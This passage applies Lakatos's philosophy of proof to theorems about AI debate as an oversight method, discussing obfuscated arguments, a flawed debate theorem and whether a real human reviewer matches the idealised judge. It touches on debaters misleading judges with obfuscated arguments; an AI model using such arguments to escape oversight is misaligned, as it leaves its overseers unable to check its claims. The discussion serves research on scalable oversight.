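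In a later essay, Lakatos argued that Cauchy's theorem about continuous functions had not been a mistake. In his view, Cauchy was working with a different theory of the number line, in which the theorem was true and the supposed counterexamples did not count. On this view, Seidel reinterpreted the proof within a new theory rather than correcting an error. Similarly, the 2018 theorem about debate is still true of debaters with unlimited computing power. Obfuscated arguments are counterexamples only to the claim that the theorem describes debaters people could build.

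Currie also defended formal proofs against Lakatos, who thought no mathematician would care about questions that a machine could settle by following rules. Currie replied that one of modern logic's great achievements was to show that there is a definite way to tell whether a supposed proof is valid. The same check applies to theorems about AI oversight. The theorem in the 2025 preprint on prover-estimator debate was false, so an attempt to write out a complete formal proof would have failed at some step and might have exposed the error sooner.

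But a formal proof would not have settled whether the theorem describes real debates. The same problem comes up near the end of the dialogue, when the class considers a proof by Henri Poincaré that replaces edges and faces with vector algebra. The new terms seem perfectly clear, but the pupils question whether they still mean what the old ones did. The theorem about debate assumes that the judge always decides the last claim correctly, so developers still have to find out how closely a reviewer with one free afternoon matches that judge.
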